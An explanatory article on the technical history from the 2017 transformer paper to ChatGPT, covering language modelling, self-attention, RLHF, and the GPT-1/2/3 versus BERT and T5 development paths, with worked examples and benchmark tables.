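# From the 2017 Transformer Paper to ChatGPT: What the Five Years Were Spent On

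## What ChatGPT was made of, and when each part appeared

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a typed conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, put it online on 30 November 2022. It runs on a transformer, a neural network design that eight people working at Google had published nearly five and a half years earlier, on 12 June 2017. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples.

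The record contains no obvious decisive discovery from near the end of those five years. ChatGPT had several parts, and some were as old as the transformer itself. The history is mostly about which parts still had to be invented after 2017, which had to be made to work, which needed bigger computers, and which only needed someone to decide to release them to the public.

### Predicting the next token

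ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. For the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", a good model might assign "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of its vocabulary. To write, the program picks a continuation according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This loop can produce an essay or a reply in a chat, since the conversation so far is text and the reply is one way of continuing it.

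The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The first transformer, a translation system introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used a shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

The adjustable numbers inside the network are its parameters. They start out random, and the first predictions are worthless. Training runs real text through the model, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer: if the text does say "tea", a model that gave it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. For a text of N tokens, the loss is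 the average:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of the loss, L, gives the perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely options the model is choosing among. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model reached a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard test text, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model tested in the same way. Low perplexity matters because the researchers also found that as the loss fell, performance rose on a broad range of language tasks for which they had not specifically trained the model.

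Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The larger of the 2017 translation models took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Within three years, the largest training runs of this kind had grown more than ten thousandfold.

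### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most of that arithmetic goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text by predicting the next token. This needs no human labels, because each prediction can be checked against the token that follows in the text. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, gave the practical reason for this approach: unlabelled text is abundant, while labelled examples of any particular task are scarce. For GPT-3, about 60 percent of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from a smaller selection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI drew more often on the sources it thought better, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the web crawl.

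Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes the model's parameters. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning at the time typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

Prompting means wording the input so that the desired output is its most likely continuation. It doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI used this method in 2018 to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Its researchers added the word "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the model then gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". OpenAI reported that this was right about 80 percent of the time, though it had not trained the model to judge reviews. Few-shot prompting also puts worked examples (typically 10 to 100 with GPT-3) before the real question.

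A pretrained model continues a text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line from a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Popescu-Belis (2026) makes the general point in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn, even from their very large training data, that an answer should follow a question.

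### The stack in November 2022

One can picture the ChatGPT of November 2022 as a stack with four layers.

At the bottom is the transformer, the network design.

The next part is pretraining at scale. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, and that this model had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained the series on both text and code.

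To tune the chatbot, OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the data it had already collected for InstructGPT. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them, and then adjusted the chatbot by trial and error to raise its scores. This last procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

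The top layer is a free web page with a box to type in. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had mainly offered its language models through an API, which lets other people's software send text to a model and get text back. Developers could do a lot with the API, but few other people could.

Tuning InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the compute and data used to pretrain it, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the model. OpenAI suggested that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that the pretrained model already has but that are hard to bring out through prompting alone. OpenAI gave no such figure in its launch announcement for ChatGPT, but it used the same methods for both models, with small differences in how it collected the data. If OpenAI's reading is right, most of what ChatGPT could do came from pretraining, and tuning made it usable by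 people who had never heard of prompting.

### Two announcements on one day

The transformer and the method of tuning a deep network to human preferences became public on the same day, so ChatGPT's parts did not appear in the order in which they build on one another.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 12 June 2017) described joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The two teams had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to act in ways the network scored highly. About 900 choices were enough. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which OpenAI published a day later, put the human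 effort at under an hour.

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT in broadly the same way, except that people compared two answers to a question instead of two clips. By January 2022 OpenAI was calling RLHF "an existing technique", so the five years were not spent waiting for that idea. In 2017 there was no language model worth tuning this way. A person can only reward good answers if the model sometimes produces them, and the transformer of June 2017 translated sentences. Adapting the method from backflips to prose also took work, because a false but fluent paragraph is much harder to spot than a bad backflip.

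Some people contributed to both the early and the later work. Tom Brown worked on the backflip project and is the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT announcement. Łukasz Kaiser, who wrote the transformer paper with seven others, is among the people OpenAI thanked when it launched ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Part of ChatGPT it bears on |
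|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer | Network |
| 12 June 2017 | DeepMind and OpenAI announce RLHF for deep networks | Tuning |
| 11 June 2018 | OpenAI presents GPT-1, a pretrained and fine-tuned transformer | Pretraining |
| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a transformer for representing text rather than continuing it | None: a rival path |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first withholds the full model | Pretraining, access |
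| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, formulas relating loss to parameters, data and compute | Pretraining |
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 | Pretraining |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens an API to selected developers | Access |
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT reaches the API | Tuning |
| May 2021 | Google demonstrates the chatbot LaMDA but does not release it | None: a rival chatbot |
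| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's Codex | Code, access |
| September–October 2021 | Google (FLAN) and an open research group (T0) fine-tune models on many tasks written as instructions | Tuning |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on its API | Tuning, access |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT | Pretraining |
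| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Access |

Most of these are dates of publication or release, and the work is always older, sometimes much older. API customers could use an early InstructGPT a full year before OpenAI announced the finished models. GPT-3.5 existed for most of 2022 before the public could chat with anything built on it. A list of announcements makes progress look more sudden than it was, especially at the last step.

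### New idea, engineering, scale, release decision

Dates alone do not explain why a step came when it did. For that it helps to sort the work into four kinds.

A *new idea* is a method that nobody had tried before. *Engineering* is making a known method work, or making it reliable and cheap enough to be useful. *Scale* is giving a method more compute or data. A *release decision* is a choice about who may use a system and on what terms.

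One step can carry several of these labels, and the big steps nearly always do. GPT-3, for example, was mainly a matter of scale. Brown and colleagues used almost the same architecture as GPT-2 and described their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up". But they also had to split a single model across many chips, which is engineering, and OpenAI made a release decision when it offered the model through an API to selected developers rather than to everyone.

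A rough way to separate the effects of scale and engineering when both change at once is to imagine giving the older method the extra compute and nothing else. This test suggests that GPT-3's gains came mostly from scale, since its loss was very close to what the trend from smaller models predicted. It does not suggest the same for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind that model, starts from the observation that making a language model bigger does not by itself make it better at doing what the user wants.

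The label "new idea" needs the most care. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) called GPT-1 "a combination of two existing ideas", and other researchers had already pretrained and fine-tuned language models built on an older kind of network. "Engineering" seems the fairer label, because most of the achievement lay in getting the combination to work across many tasks, although a first combination is, strictly speaking, something nobody had tried. The backflip work raises a similar doubt. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that others had already trained machines on human feedback, and said its own contribution was to make the approach work on far more complicated tasks. The label also depends on what people published, since a method that some company had tried and quietly dropped would look new to everybody else.

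Release decisions are easier to identify but also easier to overlook, because they don't change a model's abilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview to gather users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The company could instead have sold the same model as a paid product or tested it privately for another year.

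## The transformer: what the June 2017 paper changed

Most of the leading translation systems of early 2017 were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and updates it at every token:

h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1))

Here x(t) is the token at position t, turned into numbers, h(t−1) is the state after the previous token, and f is a small network with the same parameters at every step. The usual recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM adds gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add.

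### Why LSTMs were slow to train

Because h appears on both sides of the formula, a computer can't calculate the state at the hundredth token until it has the state at the ninety-ninth. A hundred-token text therefore takes a hundred steps in a row, however many chips are free. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the parameters, must also proceed one token at a time, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Graphics chips get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, so working in sequence leaves much of their capacity unused. Training on many sentences in parallel helps, but longer texts take up more memory, so fewer fit on the chips at once.

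Google's engineers had tried hard to get around this. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a network with eight LSTM layers for reading and eight for writing, spread over eight chips so that an upper layer could start on the first words while the layer below was still processing later ones. Only the bottom layer read the sentence in both directions, because if every reading layer had done so, each would have had to wait for the one below to finish, and only two chips could have been used at a time. Training the English–French version still took about six days on 96 graphics chips.

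Recurrent networks also had trouble relating distant words. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the transformer paper's eight authors, gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in a blog post titled *Transformer*. A recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by going through every word in between, and connections that take more steps are harder to learn.

### Self-attention, worked through with three tokens

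Self-attention connects every token to every other token directly. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard 2017 model. The network multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how much the other token matters to this one. The value is what the other token then contributes. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

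Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

This example follows the word "bank" in the text "the river bank". The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is real. Here d is 4, and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
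|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weights come from e⁰ = 1, e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The new vector for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values:

0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (1.58, 0.24)

In this example, the first number in a value stands for water and the second for money, though numbers in a real network seldom have such clear meanings. The two numbers for "bank" were equal at first, but after one round of attention the water number is more than six times the money number.

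Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from growing with d, the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token, and training could then hardly shift it.

A single weighted average can blur information together, so Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices and with keys of length 64. Eight such heads take about as much computation as one full-width head. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely a machine's translation matches a human's, translations scored 0.9 points lower with one head than with eight, and slightly lower with 32. Some of the trained heads linked grammatically related words. Several connected "making" with "more difficult" later in the same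 sentence.

Nothing in the formula depends on word order. Shuffle the tokens and the same outputs come back shuffled. The authors therefore added a position encoding to each token's vector at the start. For the token at position p, entries 2i and 2i+1 of the encoding are

sin(p / 10000^(2i/512)) and cos(p / 10000^(2i/512))

The fast waves distinguish neighbouring positions, and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of the text. The choice of waves mattered little, since position vectors learned in training gave nearly identical results.

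After attention, each token's vector passes through a small ordinary neural network, and the procedure repeats in the next layer. The 2017 translation model had six layers in its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and six in its decoder, which writes the translation.

### Parallel in training, expensive in length

No row of the attention calculation depends on the result of another row. The model can therefore compute the new vectors for "The", "river" and "bank" at the same time, and a whole layer consists mostly of a few large matrix multiplications, which are what graphics chips do best. The layers still have to run in order, but there are six of them whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand.

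A model that generates text must not use the words it is supposed to predict, so the decoder has a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and its weight to zero. In the example, "bank" comes last and keeps its weights, "river" can no longer attend to "bank", and "the" can attend only to itself. Because the correct text is already known during training, the model can make all its next-token predictions in one pass. It can't do this when generating text, because each new token depends on the one just written. Vaswani and colleagues named less sequential generation as a research goal, but the decoder-only models that followed, including ChatGPT's, still generated text token by token.

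Comparing every token with every other also means that a text of n tokens needs n² scores. By the paper's estimate, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n² × w operations and a recurrent layer n × w², where w is the width of the token vectors. With w = 512, a 50-token sentence takes 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 tokens attention takes about ten times as many operations as recurrence. These figures ignore constant factors, but they explain why the design was efficient for translating sentences and awkward for book-length texts.

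### Twelve hours on eight chips

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The "base" model, with 65 million parameters, took twelve hours to train. The big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. They compared their results with earlier systems, including both a single-model and an ensemble version of Google's own LSTM translator (an ensemble is a group of models that pool their predictions).

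| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, single LSTM model | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Wu and colleagues, LSTM ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, even the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles. On French, the base model scored below the LSTMs. The big model led on French, but that lead is less certain than it looks because one passage of the paper gives its score as 41.0, which would put it just behind the LSTM ensemble.

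For French, Google's LSTM used 576 chip-days and the big transformer used 28, about twenty times fewer. But the transformer's P100 chips were more than three times as fast as the LSTM's older chips, so the gap in FLOP is about sixfold. "Attention Is All You Need" calculated FLOP by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed, rather than by counting operations, so the LSTM's total includes time its chips may have spent waiting. That seems fair for a laboratory's budget, since idle chips cost money too, but it doesn't show that the transformer learned more from each operation.

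### What the authors inherited

Attention was nearly three years old by June 2017. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* to address a weakness of earlier neural translators, which squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Their system kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each new word, a small network scored all of those vectors for relevance, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the translator used the weighted sum. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8. When the system turned "European Economic Area" into French, the weights skipped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back a word at a time. This system already had most of the 2017 formula, but it still used recurrent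 networks to produce the vectors.

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), from a group at Google, replaced recurrence with attention. Its model matched up the words of two sentences to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It got 86.3 percent right with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy as an LSTM-based model with 3.4 million. Letting the words within each sentence attend to one another, an idea taken from Cheng, Dong and Lapata, raised this to 86.8 percent. But the model had almost no information about word order, and both it and the recurrent systems it was compared with failed to classify "A band watches the fans play" as contradicting "A band playing with fans watching". It also only had to choose among three labels, a much simpler task than writing a sentence.

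Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote that study, and according to the transformer paper's note on contributions, he proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the position encoding.

Some earlier translation models had already dropped recurrence. Convolutional networks, which combine each token with its near neighbours, processed all positions in parallel but needed more steps to link words that were further apart. "Attention Is All You Need" presented its model as the first to turn one sequence into another using self-attention without recurrence or convolution, and its novelty was largely in showing that both could be removed.

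### Wikipedia articles from half a transformer

ChatGPT has no separate encoder. Seven months after the transformer paper, a Google team that included Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, another of the paper's authors, removed the encoder from the transformer. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) wanted to generate the opening section of a Wikipedia article from web pages about its topic. They joined the source text and the article into one long sequence, separated by a marker, and trained the decoder alone to predict every next token in both. The result was a plain language model with nearly half the transformer's parameters removed.

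The team made the change to handle longer inputs. The version with an encoder did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source text and could not learn with 2,000. The decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, where the chips ran out of memory. Loss fell from 2.47 to 2.22, but overlap with the real articles also fell slightly, from 34.2 to 33.6 on a 100-point scale. To reach 11,000 tokens, the team restricted some layers to blocks of 256 tokens and compressed the keys and values in others. The best of these models reached an overlap score of 38.8.

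Two side results look more important now than they did then. The team trained a model that received only a title. Given "Wings Over Kansas", an aviation website, it wrote fluent but invented entries about a number-one album, a 1965 event hosted by Mel Brooks and a 2010 film. The team was also surprised to find that its models had learned to write people's names in the scripts of Hindi, Ukrainian and other languages, often correctly, though nobody had set them that task.

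### What the authors expected

Vaswani and colleagues expected the design to spread to other tasks. They tested it on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, and it came close to the best specialised systems with little adjustment. They also planned to try it on images, audio and video. Uszkoreit reported that the work on images and video had begun by August 2017.

The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" did not point toward the route that led to ChatGPT. The researchers trained a new network for each task, without pretraining on general text. Bigger models translated better, but going from 65 million to 213 million parameters gained only 0.6 BLEU points on the development test. That gave little reason to build a model eight hundred times bigger again, as GPT-3 would be. Liu and colleagues had a working decoder-only language model, but the next steps they recommended were better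 selection of source paragraphs and longer inputs. Any of these researchers may have privately hoped for more, but in NVIDIA's account of a 2024 panel with the transformer's authors, the original aim was the modest one of getting past the limits of recurrent networks.

The transformer counts as a new idea, supported by a good deal of engineering. Scale can't explain its advantage, because on German translation Google's LSTM ensemble used eight times the compute of the big transformer and still scored two points lower. Pooling several models is probably not the best use of extra compute, though. Google was also generous in publishing the code along with the design. By the end of that summer anyone, including OpenAI, could download it and train a transformer with a few commands.

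## GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and why most researchers followed BERT until 2020

In June 2018, a year after the transformer paper, OpenAI presented GPT-1, a decoder-only transformer that predicts the next token. Four months later, Google published BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words. BERT scored higher, and for the next two years most researchers in natural language processing worked on BERT and its relatives. ChatGPT, however, later came out of the GPT line. The researchers' choice was sensible given the evidence in 2018 and 2019, but many of them underestimated how much left-to-right models such as GPT would improve with size.

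### Pretraining before GPT

In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, at Google, trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had just processed. They then trained the same network further to classify documents. GPT-1 used nearly the same procedure, but with a Transformer instead of an LSTM.

OpenAI had its own reason to take text prediction seriously. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues there trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. A single unit inside it, which they called the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training text had no labels. Knowing the sentiment helps predict the text, since a reviewer who is angry in the first line is probably still angry in the third. Radford was later the first author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers.

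Two more systems appeared in early 2018. ELMo combined a left-to-right LSTM language model with a right-to-left one and fed their internal states as extra inputs to a separate network for each task. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, fine-tuned the language model itself, as Dai and Le had done, and got better results.

Radford and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this work when they wrote the GPT-1 paper. LSTMs had trouble with distant words, and adapting a pretrained network to a new task still required either a custom architecture, as with ELMo, or an intricate training scheme, as with ULMFiT.

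### GPT-1 and fine-tuning

OpenAI replaced the LSTM with the decoder-only transformer that Google's Wikipedia project had used a few months before. They trained it on unpublished books in genres including fantasy and romance. Each book contained thousands of words of continuous text, so the model could learn to connect distant passages. ELMo's training text was about as large, but its sentences were in shuffled order, which removed those long-range connections.

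GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept GPT-1's basic design. The three models differ mainly in size, in training text and in how people gave them tasks.

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | About 7,000 books | 40 gigabytes of web pages | 570 gigabytes of filtered web crawl, plus other web pages, books and Wikipedia |
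| Main way of setting a task | Fine-tuning | A prompt, mostly without examples | A prompt with examples |

To fine-tune GPT-1, the team added one new layer, a matrix that turns the model's final vector for the last token into a score for each possible label. The loss during fine-tuning was

L = L(task) + 0.5 × L(next token)

so the model went on predicting text while it learned the labels, which helped it generalise. The rest was a matter of writing every task as a single stretch of text. For a multiple-choice exam question, the team joined the passage, the question and one of the answers, did the same for each of the other answers, and had the model score every version. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough.

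GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets, including several where the previous best system had been built for that one task. On questions from school English exams, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent. On GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging grammar and spotting paraphrases, the score rose from 68.9 to 72.8. GPT-1 did worse than an older recurrent network at judging whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset with only about 2,500 labelled examples. It got 56 percent right, and the older network got 61.7.

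### BERT and the missing word

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, objected that a left-to-right model ignores half of the context. Take the sentence "She sat on the bank and watched the boats". GPT-1 learns from it by predicting each word from the words before:

She sat on the → bank

BERT learns by restoring a word that the training program has hidden:

She sat on the ____ and watched the boats → bank

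From the left-hand words alone, "floor" and "sofa" are as likely as "bank", and the boats all but rule them out. GPT-1 does get to "boats" eventually, but its attention mask keeps that word from changing the vector it has already computed for "bank". With m tokens hidden, BERT's loss is

L = −(1/m) · Σ ln p(hidden token i | the text with the m tokens hidden)

Simply removing GPT-1's mask would not have worked. After a layer or two, the vectors of a word's neighbours contain information about the word itself, so the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Hiding words solves this but gives the model fewer predictions to learn from. Google hid 15 percent of the tokens, which is about one word in this sentence, whereas GPT-1 makes eight predictions from it. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another, which was true in half of its training pairs. Devlin and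 colleagues took the idea of hiding words from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 for measuring how readable a text is.

The larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE against GPT-1's 72.8. That gap overstates the benefit of two-way reading, because this BERT was three times as big as GPT-1 and trained on about four times as much text, with Wikipedia added to the books GPT-1 had used. Google also built a BERT of GPT-1's size, which led GPT-1 by 79.6 to 75.1 on a slightly different average of the same tests.

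In the cleanest comparison, the two models had the same size and training data, neither was trained on the passage-pair task, and only the direction of reading differed. The two-way model beat the left-to-right one by ten points at finding the answer to a question in a passage (87.9 to 77.8) and by nine at recognising paraphrases. It led by less than two points on the other three tests, including half a point on judging sentiment. Two-way reading therefore helped a great deal with comparing two pieces of text or locating something in one, which many of the field's benchmarks required, and not much with other tasks.

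### GPT-2: tasks without training

In February 2019, OpenAI responded with *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which examined what a model can do without fine-tuning rather than how well it does after fine-tuning.

The team reasoned that performing a task means estimating p(output | input, task), and that ordinary language can express all three parts. A translation exercise, for example, can be written as a text containing an instruction, an English sentence and a French one. The web is full of similar texts that nobody wrote as exercises. On one page in GPT-2's training data, someone who hates the word "perfume" says it is better in French, "parfum". Predicting that last word well requires knowing some French. The loss on a labelled task is the ordinary next-token loss counted over only part of the text, so a perfect text predictor would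 also be perfect at the task. It was unclear whether a real model could get close to that, and early experiments suggested that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labels. But the team was encouraged by the Google model that had learned to transliterate names while being trained to write Wikipedia articles.

To train GPT-2, OpenAI needed varied text of decent quality, but raw web crawls contained a lot of gibberish. It therefore relied on votes from users of Reddit, a discussion site, to select web pages. It collected the pages behind 45 million links, each from a post that had earned at least three points from other users, which yielded 8 million documents. The engineering changes from GPT-1 were modest. They included moving the normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and building the token list from bytes so that the model could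 process any string of characters.

GPT-2 set records for predicting text on seven of eight standard datasets without training on any of them, but its performance on other tasks was uneven. On conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. A system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89. To get summaries of news articles, the team typed "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after the text. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. They were much worse without the cue, so the cue did prompt GPT-2 to summarize.

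GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU points translating English into French, slightly less than replacing each word using a machine-made dictionary. It scored 11.5 translating French into English, although the team had tried to filter non-English pages out of the training data and only ten megabytes of French remained. It answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and the smallest model in the study answered less than 1 percent. Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried a hundred of the questions and got 14 right.

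For translation and trivia, GPT-2's prompts included a few solved examples, so few-shot prompting was already in use in 2019, though the paper gave it little emphasis. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI called GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able". They also said it was unclear whether more data and a bigger model could make up for the inefficiency of reading text in only one direction, which BERT had shown.

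### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

OpenAI made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, encouraged by the scaling laws some of its researchers had just worked out. The only notable design change was that in alternate layers each token attended only to a limited band of other tokens, which saves computation.

Brown and colleagues then studied few-shot prompting systematically. They used it, for example, on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word is missing, so an ordinary language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. The researchers put solved examples before the real passage, in the form "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". After several of these, the most likely continuation is a single word.

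| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 with examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0%, best earlier result |
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions, from memory | 71.2% | 60.5%, best fine-tuned model working from memory |
| WiC | Whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1%, best fine-tuned model; guessing gives 50% |

The TriviaQA score beat the 68 percent scored by a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. OpenAI had tried to remove test passages from the training data, but a bug left many in, including LAMBADA passages, and retraining would have cost too much. GPT-3 did about as well on the LAMBADA passages that were certainly not in the training data as it did on the full set.

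GPT-3 failed on WiC, even after Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt. It was also weak at deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected its one-way design, since both tasks benefit from looking back and comparing. They guessed that a two-way model of the same size would do better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning.

The success of few-shot prompting depended heavily on model size. On LAMBADA, adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty. A university group that tried the method on a small model in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it did not work.

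Nobody knew quite what the examples in the prompt did, either. A model might learn a new task from them, or it might only recognise one it had seen in training. Brown and colleagues thought the answer varied by task. Using a made-up word correctly after one definition looks like new learning, but the ability to translate must come from pretraining, because a handful of sentence pairs is too few to learn a language from. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

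### Why BERT was the obvious choice

Anyone could download BERT and its code. Starting from Google's pretrained model, a researcher could reproduce every result in the paper within an hour on a single AI chip rented from Google, or in a few hours on a graphics card. GPT-1 took similar effort to use and scored lower. The capabilities GPT-2 added did not yet work well, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model.

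In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of these years, based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the time, remembered that "so many projects were dropped on the floor" when BERT came out. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoc, recalled her group deciding it had to work on BERT because that was the trend. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a "gold rush" into ever larger models after BERT's success. These are impressions, some of them several years old, and none is based on a count of papers, but they agree with one another and with the benchmark results.

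A large experiment at Google strengthened the case against decoder-only models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, like the original transformer. T5 treats every task as text in and text out, and it was trained to fill in short stretches of missing text. Given "She sat on ____ watched the boats", it should write "the bank and". After fine-tuning on a single task, encoder-decoder models did better than decoder-only ones. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2, so Google was also scaling up its models. Because T5 includes a decoder, Popescu-Belis's summary of the period as Google developing encoders while OpenAI turned to decoders is slightly too simple.

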